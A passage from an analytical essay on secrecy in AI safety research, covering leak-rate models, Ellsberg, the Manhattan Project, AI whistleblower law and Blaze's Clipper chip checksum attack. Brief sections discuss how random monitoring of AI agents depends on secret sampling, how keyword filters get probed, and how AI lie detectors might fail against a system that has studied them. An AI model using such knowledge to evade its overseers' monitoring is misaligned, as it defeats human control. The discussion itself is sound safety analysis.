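| 2,000 | 4.09 in a million | 0.8% | 7.8% | 7.9% |
| 20 | 1 in 100 | 17% | 84% | 87% |
| 2,000 | 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At the floor rate, 20 people could expect to keep a secret for the rest of their lives. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of leaking it each year, they would probably lose it within four years. The last row also shows the effect of the cap, because 2,000 people would be expected to produce about 20 leaks a year, yet Grimes's formula still gives the secret a 37% chance of surviving the first year. Multiplying together each person's chance of staying silent gives it practically no chance.

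So the formula can't settle whether a small safety group can keep a secret, because the answer depends almost entirely on the value of p. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Ross, 2022) makes a similar point about conspiracy theories. The argument that someone would have talked works against theories that need huge numbers of conspirators, but it does not rule out a small group that never has to tell anyone else.

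### The secrets that never came out

The main objection to Grimes's estimate is that he used only secrets that had been exposed. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that nobody can work out what share of secrets come out, because nobody can count those that are still secret.

The error could be large. Suppose 100 agencies each have a secret that 1,000 people know, and five of the secrets come out within six years. The true leak rate is then about 9 in a million per person per year. A researcher who hears only about the five failures, and assumes as Grimes did that each had an even chance of coming out by then, will estimate about 120 in a million, roughly 14 times the true rate.

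Grimes saw this problem but thought his generous numbers elsewhere more than offset it. His figure of 30,000 for PRISM is the entire staff of the NSA. If only 1,000 of them knew about the programme, the leak rate would be 30 times higher than he estimated. The two errors bias his estimate in opposite directions and there is no way to tell which is larger, so his floor could be too high for some secrets and far too low for others.

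Hagen also doubts that the three cases have enough in common for us to learn much from them about other secrets. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals and kept the truth mainly from the men they were studying. Snowden took extraordinary personal risks and prepared his disclosure with great care, so his behavior is a poor guide to what an ordinary employee will do.

Counting leaks directly doesn't give a consistent answer either. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014), the Manhattan Project led to more than 1,500 investigations of unauthorised disclosures. If the project had about 120,000 people for three years, that is roughly 4 leaks per 1,000 people per year, or a thousand times Grimes's floor. In a LessWrong discussion, *Snowdenizing UFAI*, a commenter noted that about five million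 Americans held high security clearances and guessed that 10 to 20 of them had leaked for ethical reasons in two decades. That is 1 or 2 leaks per ten million people per year.

The two rates differ by a factor of more than 20,000, largely because they measure different things. A careless remark about a construction site counts towards the first but not the second, and most people with a clearance never learn anything that would trouble their conscience. The Manhattan Project also contradicts Grimes's assumption that one leak is enough to expose a secret, because most Americans learned about the bomb from the news of Hiroshima despite all those earlier disclosures.

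A secret may not need to last long, either. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady, who points out that many conspiracies succeed even though they are later exposed, because they needed secrecy only until they reached their goal. Company A, with its eight-month pause, would be in that position.

### Leaks and rediscovery together

A technical secret can end through a leak or through rediscovery, and it survives only if neither happens. If the two are independent, their probabilities of not happening multiply. Let r be the yearly rate of rediscovery and λ the yearly rate of leaks from the whole group, which is close to N × p when p is small. The chance that the secret survives t years is

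exp(−rt) × exp(−λt) = exp(−(r + λ)t).

The rates add, so the half-life is ln 2 / (r + λ). The table gives it for a typical scientific result (r = 0.025) and for a heavily studied problem (r = 0.25).

| People who know | Leak rate per person per year | Half-life, typical result | Half-life, heavily studied problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.09 in a million | 28 years | 2.8 years |
| 2,000 | 4.09 in a million | 21 years | 2.7 years |
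| 20 | 1 in 100 | 3.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 2,000 | 1 in 100 | under 2 weeks | under 2 weeks |

Before a group spends money on security, it should find out whether its secret is more likely to be leaked by staff or discovered independently by rivals. If 20 loyal people hold the answer to a popular question, stricter rules for staff will gain them almost nothing, because rivals will find the answer anyway. If an obscure result is known to 2,000 people who gossip as much as most people do, almost all the risk is that one of them will leak it.

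Suppose 200 people at Company A know the method that keeps it ahead. At a rediscovery rate of 1/4 a year, there is an 85% chance that no rival finds it within eight months. At Grimes's lowest leak rate, leaks barely change that. But if each person has a 1 in 100 chance of leaking the method each year, the chance that nobody leaks it in eight months is 26%, and the chance that it is neither leaked nor rediscovered is 22%.

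The sum is wrong if one event makes the other more likely. A partial leak, such as a rumour that a company has solved a problem, may raise r by sending rivals looking for the solution. Leaks may also cluster, since an employee who sees a colleague speak out and keep their job has less to fear.

### Ellsberg's claim

Daniel Ellsberg worked on Vietnam policy in the Pentagon and later at the RAND Corporation. In 1971 he gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret 7,000-page history of American decisions about the war. In his memoir *Secrets*, quoted in Daily Kos' *The Cult of Secrecy in Government and the Undermining of Democracy*, he wrote that "the overwhelming majority of secrets do not leak to the American public", even when thousands of insiders know them. He thought officials encouraged the common belief that nothing stays secret in Washington because it made journalists and their readers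 less suspicious.

Ellsberg's main example is 1964. President Lyndon Johnson campaigned for re-election that year promising that he sought no wider war, while his subordinates were planning one for soon after the vote. Ellsberg said in the interview that at least hundreds of people in the government knew, and probably thousands. If 1,000 people knew for six months, and each had a 1 in 100 chance per year of leaking, the chance that all of them would keep quiet was less than 1%. If Ellsberg was right about the numbers, such officials must leak much less often than that.

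In his 2010 essay *Secrecy and National Security Whistleblowing*, Ellsberg counted only two disclosures on the scale of the Pentagon Papers in the seventy years of the modern secrecy system: his own and the recent WikiLeaks releases. He also estimated that a situation serious enough to justify a disclosure on that scale had arisen every couple of years. By that estimate, insiders fully exposed two of about 35 such situations, or 6%.

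Ellsberg wanted more people to leak, and another reader of the same files might have found fewer scandals in them. But he avoided the mistake Hagen sees in Grimes, because he had read secrets while they were still secret. His 6% counts only large releases of documents, so it leaves out many smaller leaks.

Ellsberg thought careers explained most of officials' silence, but not all of it. Officials also feel honoured to be trusted with secrets, and their colleagues become their whole social world. After his trial ended in 1973, almost no former colleague would be seen in a room with him for at least fifteen years. A Harvard professor once asked a class of first-year students whether they admired what Ellsberg had done. Nearly all raised their hands, but very few did when the professor asked who would hire Ellsberg.

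Ellsberg also thought that testimony alone would rarely be enough, because officials would deny it and most people would believe the officials. Leakers therefore have to bring documents, which puts them at greater personal risk. It also means that an organisation that can stop people copying files has some protection even from employees who are willing to talk.

Officials mostly hid this material from other Americans. Ellsberg observed that foreign governments do not vote in American elections or control an agency's budget, so officials often have more reason to fear Congress, rival agencies and the public.

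### Keeping the bomb from Congress

In 1944 Congress authorised $800 million for the Manhattan Project's atomic bomb through an innocuous clause whose purpose only eight of its 531 members knew, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* adds that congressional leaders helped to hide the money in larger bills and told other members that it was for the war effort and should not be questioned.

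Harry Truman nearly found out about the Manhattan Project while he was a senator. He led a committee that looked for waste in war spending, and in June 1943 it began asking about land purchases near Pasco in Washington State, where the army was about to build the Hanford reactors. According to OSTI's *Harry Truman*, General Groves had Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, ask Truman not to investigate the site. Truman agreed, on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility. Truman became vice president in January 1945, but the Atomic Heritage Foundation says he did not learn about the project until he became president that April.

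Congress knew something about the Manhattan Project. Robert Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, wrote in a memo that he and General George Marshall had testified about it to a House subcommittee in closed, off-the-record sessions. When they asked for large sums, they had mentioned the project in general terms to explain why. Members had also heard a good deal about it from their constituents, since the army could not hide enormous building sites from the people who lived nearby, even if it could keep their purpose secret.

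By then spies had been reporting to the Soviet government for years. The secrecy worked best against people with a legal right to ask questions, partly because they, unlike Soviet intelligence, could be persuaded not to. Truman dropped his inquiry at Stimson's request because Stimson had a good reputation.

An AI safety group might reasonably want to hide a dangerous method from a foreign state or a criminal. But if it applies the same secrecy rules to everyone, it may keep the method from regulators for years and from the foreign state for only a few months.

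### The price of speaking at an AI company

Whether an insider talks depends partly on what they would lose. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* describes the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea of "defectibility". A conspiracy is defectible if its members lose little and gain a lot by leaving. An AI company can give its employees much more to lose, because their shares may be worth more than everything else they own.

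In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbade them ever to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Employees who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April, refused, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the report, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares and would not do so, and it released former employees from the promise not to criticise it.

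The agreements covered criticism as well as confidential information, so a former safety researcher could have broken one by giving an opinion of the company's published work. They could also make silence misleading, because before May 2024 an outsider who saw few former employees complain might have concluded that few had reason to.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked that employees be free to go public without punishment if those channels failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws gave too little protection because they mainly cover illegal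 acts, while many of the risks from AI were not yet regulated.

Much earlier, *Snowdenizing UFAI*, whose title refers to "unfriendly AI", proposed that researchers pledge to fight unsafe AI projects, if necessary by telling the public. The pledge was meant less to produce leaks than to make managers fear them, and so screen staff more slowly and restrict access to files. Commenters replied that a secret project would hire people who had not taken the pledge, and would end up with fewer staff who worried about safety. This objection is serious for a pledge but weaker for a law, which protects every employee it covers and doesn't identify the likely whistleblowers in advance.

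### What the law now requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report that the developer has broken the act or that a catastrophic risk has created a specific and substantial danger. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

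The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who notices such a risk has to rely on more general laws. It also covers only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, not reports to a newspaper.

That second limit makes sense if some safety results are hazardous. Leak rates can differ by audience, and a good law makes overseers more likely to hear about a problem without making rivals more likely to hear about a method. Small changes in people's willingness to report have a large effect. If 50 people know about a danger and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 22%. If the law raises each person's chance to 5%, it becomes 92%.

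The act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But most incidents count only if they involve death or injury, or show a clear increase in catastrophic risk. The state does not have to release the reports to people who request public records.

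Illinois has passed a law on audits. Outside auditors can help where whistleblowing fails, because they don't rely on an employee risking a career. But they need access to the right records, and an inquiry can end when the people under investigation ask for it to stop, as happened with Truman's committee.

### Two delays in 2026

In September 2026, after a press report, Google confirmed that one of its Gemini models had got into the systems of three companies during a test in May. A test like this is safety research, and other developers running similar tests could have used the result immediately.

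OpenAI told Australia on 10 September about an intrusion that took place in June and that the company discovered in August. OpenAI took between one and three months to discover the intrusion, and then between 10 and 40 days to tell Australia. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident, as California's 15-day deadline does, can shorten only the second delay. If California's deadline had applied, OpenAI would have met it only by discovering the intrusion on or after 26 August.

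Like Grimes's data, both cases are limited to incidents that came out. They are good evidence that a large AI company can go for months without the public learning of a serious test failure, but they can't show how long such a secret usually lasts. Google's confirmation followed a press report, so nobody can tell how long the company would otherwise have stayed silent.

Before announcing an incident, a company may need time to close the hole its model used, warn the victims and check its facts. An early announcement could also help attackers. These reasons would justify telling the victims and a regulator first and the public a few weeks later. A delay of months is harder to justify unless the repair takes that long.

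### Secret from the public but not from spies

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Kokotajlo predicted that the first company to build AGI would hide it for as long as it could. He defined AGI as an AI at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. He estimated that companies already had important new capabilities for three to nine months before the public heard of them. He expected company leaders to try to lengthen this gap because they feared a public backlash, faster competition and a government shutdown.

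Kokotajlo argued that secrecy would leave only a few dozen people checking whether the AI was safe, and an equally small group of executives and officials deciding which of their warnings to take seriously. If the AI had goals its developers didn't intend, they might well miss it. If it obeyed them, they would have unprecedented power over everyone else. He also thought company leaders would tell the president early, even if their motives were bad, which would make an employee who came forward later look like a traitor rather than someone with news.

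The benefit of secrecy would be small. Kokotajlo expected the Chinese government to learn the secrets through spying and hacking even if the American public did not know them. He compared this to the Manhattan Project, which stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He had once opposed openness because he thought announcements would make rivals race harder, but by 2025 he believed they were already racing about as hard as they could.

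The historical comparison supports Kokotajlo on who is easiest to keep uninformed, but less so on how much harm an announcement would do. Soviet officials distrusted their spies' reports and made the bomb their top priority only after Hiroshima. A foreign government with stolen reports of an AI breakthrough might also hesitate to spend heavily in response until the company confirmed them. Kokotajlo's case is stronger if rivals are already spending all they can, because confirmation would then change little.

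He thought companies should keep the weights secret, but that the public should know what the newest systems can do. Outside scientists should be able to study those systems and criticise the company's safety case, its written argument that the system is safe enough. He suggested that once its models reached a certain score on agreed tests, a company should publish its best internal results and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model it used internally. It should also let employees criticise the safety case in public without getting approval first.

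This fits the difference between the two reasons for secrecy. A safety case mostly explains why a company thinks its AI won't cause harm, and Kokotajlo doubted that reading one would help a rival go faster. That will often be right, though a case that explains in detail how a safeguard works could help someone get around it. Ten thousand researchers would also be very unlikely to keep a secret. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of leaking in a given year, we should expect about two leaks a week, so a company could show them only what it was willing to make public.

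A reader replied that openness would not spread power as Kokotajlo hoped. If the developers told the government, the president could take control, and no existing process would let humanity as a whole decide what such an AI should do. Kokotajlo's proposals do leave the decisions with the same small group, but he claimed only that more people would take part in the argument beforehand, which makes mistakes less likely.

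### Fewer people who could talk

Companies increasingly use AI systems to do research, and Kokotajlo expected this to let secret projects use fewer people. That could make leaks much less likely. If 1,000 employees know about a breakthrough and each has a 1 in 100 chance of leaking it per year, the chance that it stays secret for nine months is about 0.05%. If AI systems do most of the work and only 30 people know, the chance is about 80%.

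AI systems are easier to control than employees. A company can record everything they write, delete their memory of a project, and give each one only the information its task requires. It can also use them to watch the human staff for signs that someone plans to leak information. Groves had to build separate towns to impose weaker versions of these controls, and Condon resigned over the restrictions.

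But the number of people who know falls only if the company keeps the rest out. Replacing a researcher with an AI does not help much if the researcher moves to another team and still talks to former colleagues. Managers, security staff, lawyers and the people who pay for the computing will also need to be told something about what the computing is for. And if the company suddenly dismisses hundreds of researchers, outsiders will learn something from that, as they did from the physicists' silence in 1942.

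The 30 who remain may also leak at a different rate from the 1,000. A company would choose people it trusts and give them more to lose, which lowers the rate. But they would know more about the project and have better access to documents, so a leak from one of them could do more damage to the secret than a rumour from a junior engineer. Documents matter because people have heard many exaggerated claims about AI and may mistake an employee's warning for advertising unless it comes with evidence.

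Automation would not slow rediscovery, and it might speed it up if rivals had similar AI systems. At r = 1/4, a company with no human leakers would still have a 17% chance of losing a technical secret within nine months. It could hide its role in the breakthrough for much longer, as GCHQ did with public-key cryptography.

AI systems that do research could also become a new source of leaks. Kokotajlo asked whether an AI should always obey its instructions, or defy them and alert the public or the government if the people in charge appeared to be abusing their power. A developer that wants secrecy will train its systems never to do this, and one that allows it has to accept some false alarms. Even an AI that never reports anyone produces written records as it works. If the company has to keep these records, an auditor could learn far more from them than from interviewing human staff.

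## What secrecy does to the quality of research

Most scientists get their work checked for mistakes by colleagues who read their papers. A group that keeps its results secret loses most of those readers. An auditor who reads a company's records may also find honest mistakes in its research, as well as misconduct.

How much secrecy harms research depends on who is kept from reading it. Suppose a team of 20 shares a wrong assumption, and each member has a 1% chance of noticing because they all learned the subject the same way. The chance that anyone notices is 18%. Doubling the team raises it to 33%. Showing the original team's work to five outsiders instead, each with a 10% chance of noticing, raises it to 52%. A secret project can usually hire more people, but it may struggle to find people who think differently from its current team.

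### Kantrowitz's case for openness

*The Weapon of Openness* (Kantrowitz, 1989) argues that secrecy harms research far more than its users realise. Arthur Kantrowitz, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College who had chaired an industrial research laboratory, took his title from the physicist Niels Bohr, who called openness the best weapon of a democracy. Publishing also helps a country's adversaries, so Bohr's claim was that an open society gains more from it than they do.

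Kantrowitz limited his argument to technology that countries develop during a long peacetime rivalry. He did not object to hiding the positions of submarines, and he accepted that secrecy often works in war. He also warned readers about bias on both sides, because researchers like him are rewarded for publishing and so favour openness, while people inside secret programmes gain status from access to deeper secrets.

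One argument that secrecy harms research starts from the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that science progresses by trial and the elimination of error. An unexpected idea can be tried only if someone listens to it. New ideas rarely win acceptance inside a hierarchy, so an inventor usually has to persuade people outside it first. In a secret project, there may be nobody outside to persuade.

Kantrowitz distinguished ordinary errors from cherished ones. People can correct an ordinary error, such as a slip in a calculation, without embarrassing anyone powerful, and a secret team can do this fairly well. A cherished error is one that powerful people want to keep for reasons of prestige, politics or money. For example, the director of a missile defence programme might have promised the government that its sensors can tell warheads from decoys. In open science, a critic can challenge that claim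 in a journal the director doesn't control. But if the project is secret, everyone who hears the criticism may work for the director, so whoever has more power tends to win, even if both sides argue in technical language.

Kantrowitz thought this mattered most for ambitious projects. A team making a small improvement to a known machine can plan most of the work, but a team attempting a large advance will make errors nobody foresaw. Controlling AI systems more capable than any that exist would be a large advance. If a safety group has built its reputation and funding on one theory, that theory can become a cherished error even if everyone in the group is honest.

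The essay's historical evidence is thin. Kantrowitz observed that during the industrial revolution, technology developed fastest in western Europe and America, where openness was greatest. Those countries also had unusual markets, laws and natural resources, and the comparison can't show what happens when one laboratory stops publishing. His account of cherished errors is more convincing, because most people who have worked in an organisation will recognise the mechanism it describes.

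### An advantage that wears off

Kantrowitz also claimed that secrecy gets worse with time. In 1982 President Reagan signed an order that forbade officials to classify information to hide crimes, inefficiency or embarrassing mistakes. Kantrowitz remarked that this meant telling criminals not to conceal their crimes, and he thought the order's list of forbidden motives showed how officials actually use secrecy.

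He compared this corruption to a contagious disease. A manager classifies the report of a failed test, keeps the budget and gets away with it. Colleagues see that this works and do the same. As more people do it, the rule becomes harder to enforce, and the habit spreads faster.

The practice of using secrecy to get ahead takes time to spread, so a new organisation can benefit from secrecy for a while. Kantrowitz thought this explained the American successes of the Second World War. The government had just set up its wartime scientific organisations, and the people who joined them may not have tolerated colleagues who used secrecy in this way. He was convinced that the war would have gone quite differently if the United States had entered it with a well-developed secrecy system.

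It matters a lot whether the harm secrecy does to research quality stays fixed or grows. Suppose a project gains 10 units a year from secrecy because rivals can't copy it, and at first loses 4 units a year through worse research. If the loss stays at 4, secrecy is worth having indefinitely. If the loss rises steadily by 1 unit a year, it outweighs the yearly gain after six years, and after twelve years the total loss equals the total gain.

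An organisation that keeps its research secret might not notice when the harm from secrecy starts to outweigh the benefits, because the benefits appear early and the harm builds up slowly. The public may also learn about its old successes while its recent failures are still secret, so it can keep a good reputation after its research has got worse.

### What the NSA's objections imply

Kantrowitz drew some of his evidence from the NSA, whose former director, Admiral Bobby Inman, had objected to open research on cryptography. The researchers were a handful of mathematicians with no access to the agency's secrets, yet the agency claimed that their work would show other countries that their own codes were insecure, and might lead to codes that even the NSA could not break.

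Kantrowitz inferred that the NSA expected other countries' best secret efforts to miss techniques that a small open programme would find. He asked whether, if secrecy made foreign agencies miss such techniques, it might do the same to the NSA.

The NSA's objection to open research might be a sign that its secret research was weak, but the agency could have objected even if its research was strong. Suppose open researchers find 30% of the useful techniques, a foreign agency has found 40% and the NSA has found 90%, all independently. The foreign agency then learns 18% of the techniques from the open work (0.3 × 0.6), while the NSA learns only 3% (0.3 × 0.1). The NSA would have good reason to object even though it had little to learn. Its secret research was sometimes both sound and well ahead of open work, as with differential cryptanalysis.

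Still, 3% can matter a lot if it includes a way to break the NSA's own codes. Kantrowitz valued open research mainly as an early warning, because he thought secret bureaucracies had often overestimated how secure their codes were. He proposed small, open research programmes with no access to the secret ones. His example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. The government would keep the design of any particular decoy secret, while open researchers studied whether a defence could tell decoys from warheads at all. Similarly, an AI developer could keep the details of its monitoring system secret and pay outsiders to study how such systems fail.

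### Do secret organisations get worse?

Kantrowitz's critics accept that secrecy harms research, but doubt that the harm keeps growing. One critic compared the secret technical work that the NSA and many defence contractors did in the 1980s with their work in the 1950s, and saw no dramatic decline after thirty years of supposed corruption. Growing budgets could have hidden a decline, and these organisations might have done even better in the open. But the critic argued, reasonably, that anyone who claims the harm grows has to show it.

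It is hard to show how secrecy affects the quality of research, because outsiders can't easily judge an organisation that hides its work. When readers of Kantrowitz's essay discussed the NSA, one guessed that it was about 30 years ahead of public cryptography. Another offered to bet against this at odds of 15 to 1, and thought a lead of more than three years overall, or ten in a neglected area, was implausible. Whether someone thinks the agency has thrived in secret may depend on which estimate they accept.

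Private companies are a more familiar counterexample. They usually develop products in secret, and many of the products are excellent. A defender of Kantrowitz can explain this in several ways:

- Competitors punish a company quickly if it makes bad decisions.
- Companies that decay go out of business, so an industry can stay healthy even if secrecy slowly harms every company in it.
- Commercial secrets are often short. Apple may need to hide a new product for two or three years.
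- A company can show its work to outside experts who sign a confidentiality agreement, which is easier than getting them a government security clearance.

These explanations reconcile commercial success with Kantrowitz's argument, but some don't apply to AI safety. Customers soon find out if a telephone has a bad battery, but they can't tell whether an AI model has goals that its developer failed to notice, so competition will do little to correct the developer's mistake.

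Secrecy can also improve people's judgement. Ministers may speak more honestly in a private meeting, and a researcher who doesn't have to justify every choice to outsiders can follow an unfashionable idea. A careful and honest researcher might do better work this way, though a careless one's mistakes would be more likely to go unnoticed. We can't tell which of these effects is larger just by listing them.

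### Telling a fixed cost from a growing one

Researchers could distinguish between the two possibilities by comparing, over time, how long open and secret laboratories take to find serious errors in their own work. These numbers are invented to show the difference.

| | Open laboratory | Secret laboratory | Extra delay from secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 months | 15 months | 5 months |
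| 19 years later, if the cost is fixed | 12 months | 17 months | 5 months |
| 19 years later, if the cost grows | 12 months | 30 months | 18 months |

The open laboratory also gets a little slower, perhaps because its research has become harder. Looking only at the secret laboratory would therefore mix the effects of secrecy with the effects of age. A statistician could write the delay as

Y = a + bS + cT + d(S × T),

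where S is 1 for a secret laboratory and 0 for an open one, and T is the number of years since the first measurement. The fixed cost of secrecy is b, which is 5 months here. Kantrowitz's growing cost is d. It is zero if the cost is fixed, and about 0.7 months per year in the last row of the table.

Historians could use declassified archives to measure how long secret projects took to correct some of their errors, by noting when someone inside first pointed out an error and when the project corrected it. An organisation could also plant known errors in internal reports each year and count how many its staff found. Comparing different organisations would remain risky because the worst secret laboratories may have shut down, leaving only the better ones to study. The clearest evidence would come from a laboratory that changed its policy. If it ended twenty years of secrecy and quickly became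 as good as comparable open laboratories, the damage was reversible.

No one appears to have made such measurements, so Kantrowitz's claim that secrecy does growing harm remains a plausible guess. The growth also matters more for some secrets than for others. Company A, which wants to hide its methods during an eight-month safety pause, should worry mainly about b, while a group that plans to hide a dual-use result for ten years should also worry about d.

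### When nobody can check the danger

Secrecy may do a lot of harm to research even early on, because a group loses feedback from the first day. The essay *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023) describes how this happens in AI safety, based on its author's own observations. People who keep an idea to themselves because they think it is hazardous can't learn from others that it is already known or doesn't work. They may then overrate its originality and power, which gives them more reason to keep it secret.

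The essay adds that researchers have an incentive to call their work dangerous, because it suggests they have found something important and nobody else can inspect the work to dispute it. Some may make this claim cynically, but honest researchers will also misjudge the danger if they never learn when they were wrong. Critics of secrecy in biological threat research report a related problem, in which junior researchers defer to senior ones without knowing their reasons.

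These are one writer's impressions, and the essay doesn't count how many secrets later proved harmless. The writer doesn't oppose all secrecy, and says in a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion *The problem with infohazards as a concept* that someone who found a way to train AI 100 times faster should generally not share it. But the writer thinks safety researchers hide too much. A group could test this by asking a few trusted outsiders to judge a sample of its secrets.

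### The Clipper chip

The Clipper chip shows what an outsider can find in a secret design. In April 1993 the US government announced this chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but still let investigators with a court order listen in. The NSA had designed it in secret with help from government standards experts. Each call was encrypted and decrypted with its own session key. The cipher, Skipjack, used an 80-bit key, so someone guessing the key would face 2^80 possibilities, or about 1.2 trillion trillion.

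Before a conversation began, each chip sent the other a 128-bit packet for the investigators. It contained three things:

- the chip's serial number (32 bits)
- the session key, encrypted with a second key that was unique to the chip (80 bits)
- a checksum, which is a short number calculated from other data so that a receiver can detect errors (16 bits)

The chip then encrypted the whole packet with a key common to all the chips. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's unique key. Investigators could intercept the packet, read the serial number and ask the agencies for the two halves. They could then recover the session key and listen to the call.

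The designers expected some users to try to leave the packet out, so a chip would refuse to decrypt a call until it had received a valid packet. But the receiving chip didn't know the other chip's unique key, so it couldn't tell whether the encrypted session key was genuine. It could only verify the checksum.

Matt Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, showed how to exploit this. Blaze worked at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. A 16-bit checksum has only 2^16, or 65,536, possible values, so a random packet has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A user could feed random packets to a chip until it accepted one. The chance of success within n attempts is

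1 − (1 − 1/65,536)^n,

which is about 63% after 65,536 attempts. The user could then send the fake packet at the start of a call. The other chip would accept it and Skipjack would protect the conversation as usual, but investigators who opened the packet would find a useless key.

Blaze estimated in his draft that the search would take 28 minutes, too long to wait for a telephone call to start but acceptable for some other uses. A 32-bit checksum would have made the search 65,536 times longer, or about three and a half years. The designers had no room for a longer checksum because the serial number, the encrypted key and the existing checksum already filled the 128 bits.

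The government had kept the details of the packet secret, but Blaze worked out some of them by experiment. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that the NSA gave him sample cards containing a closely related chip and agreed that he could publish what he found. The chip rejected a valid packet whenever he changed a single bit of it, and it also rejected packets left over from earlier session keys. From such experiments he worked out what the checksum must depend on, and a search confirmed its length.

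### An error or a choice?

The flaw did not let eavesdroppers listen to anyone's calls, and the government played it down. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist on the team the government had chosen to evaluate Clipper, told The New York Times (1994) that the flaw did not undermine the system, though it was good to know about. NIST, the government's standards institute, said in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that government researchers had known that users could defeat the packet and had accepted this because doing so took so much time and trouble. It added that anyone who wanted to avoid wiretaps could more easily use another encryption device.

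If NIST was right that the designers found the weakness and decided to accept it, Clipper is weak evidence that secret teams miss errors. But the designers had not told the people debating whether the country should adopt the system, even though it was built this way solely to give investigators access. NIST also made its claim only after Blaze's paper had reached the press. Outsiders still can't tell from its statement whether the designers discussed the 16-bit checksum or thought of an excuse later.

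Blaze had advantages that a critic inside the NSA would have lacked. Some executives at AT&T, the only company to make a full product with Clipper, couldn't understand why he would want to publish. But his managers at Bell Laboratories defended him because they thought a scientist's job was to tell the truth, and they had enough independence to protect someone who embarrassed their own company.

Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even without his work, because it required expensive hardware just as software encryption was becoming cheap, and because a database of everyone's keys would attract thieves. None of these objections depended on secret information, and critics had raised many of them almost as soon as the government announced the plan.

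### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long had a rule against relying on secret designs. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if it falls into enemy hands. In modern terms, a system should be secure even when an attacker knows everything about it except the key.

The principle rests on a practical difference between keys and designs. A user can replace a stolen key in seconds, but every device shares the same design, which thousands of people may need to know and which could take years to replace. A designer who assumes that the enemy already has the design also has less to lose by publishing it, and critics can then look for flaws. The US government followed this approach after Clipper, when it chose AES, which became its standard cipher in 2001, through an open international competition.

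Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if an enemy learns its design. He did not say that secret designs are bad or that everyone must publish. An agency can design a cipher to meet this standard and still keep it secret, as the NSA did with Skipjack until 1998. Blaze's attack was on the Clipper chip's key escrow system and did not break Skipjack, the cipher the chip used.

Kerckhoffs's principle carries over best to safety methods that face an opponent. Suppose a company lets an AI agent work on its computers and inspects a random 10% of the agent's actions. If the agent attempts 20 harmful actions, the chance that the company inspects at least one is 88%. The company can publish this rule, because knowing it doesn't help the agent unless the agent can also predict which actions the company will inspect. Those random choices must stay secret, like the key to a cipher. So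 must the questions in a private safety test, which the company can replace if they leak. A filter that works only because attackers haven't learned which words it blocks violates the principle, and customers will discover the words by trying them.

The analogy has limits. A modern cipher can resist an attacker who knows the design, but no existing lie detector for AI is certain to work on a system that has studied it. Hiding an imperfect detector may help until researchers find a better one, as long as the company doesn't mistake it for a strong one. Kerckhoffs was also concerned only with whether a system would protect its user, so his principle doesn't help with a dual-use result, where the worry is that a published method will also work for someone who wants to misuse it.

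### Slowing friends more than rivals

A group can protect some of the quality of its secret work by sharing it with selected allies. In a discussion of secrecy among people worried about AI, a critic who had spent much of a career around secrets argued that this often fails. The critic, who had MIRI's nondisclosure policy in mind, agreed that people should think before they publish, but objected to making secrecy the default and treating it as if it had no downsides.

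One argument against secrecy is that it slows AI safety researchers more than their rivals. Once more than two or three people know something interesting, secrecy can only slow its spread. The information moves in jumps, and spreads much faster once it reaches a community that sees why it matters. AI safety researchers are scattered over many small groups, and nobody knows in advance who will need a given result, so they hear about it late, through rumours and negotiations over who may tell whom. A large company or government agency has an internal network, so once one employee learns the secret, everyone there who can use it may soon have it too. The large organisation is also better at hiding what it discovers next.

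A small calculation shows when this could be true. Suppose any outside group has a 39% chance of hearing a secret by rumour within a year. A single rival then has a 39% chance of learning it. If solving a safety problem takes three allied groups that all know the result, the chance that all three hear it by rumour is 0.39³, or 6%. But if the group that found the result can identify those three allies, it can tell them on the first day, and the rival's chance is still 39%. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether a group knows who its useful allies are.

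Another participant cited Apple as an example of successful secrecy. The critic replied that Apple is a single organisation with a clear boundary and procedures that everyone knows. It can identify which employees need a piece of information, and a Google employee who stole Apple's secrets would risk being fired for sharing them. A loose community of safety researchers has few of these advantages.

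Secrecy also hampers ordinary conversations. One person in the field described starting many of them with 5 to 25 minutes of discussion about what each side could repeat, and often declining to hear secrets at all. Clearer rules might help. Conjecture, an AI safety company, published its internal secrecy policy partly to help organisations work together, although it accepted that secrecy can hurt productivity.

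Secrecy also reduces a safety group's influence. People are unlikely to stop a profitable AI project because of a warning given without reasons, and the group can't always tell in advance whose project it will need to warn about.

### Does alignment need an open field?

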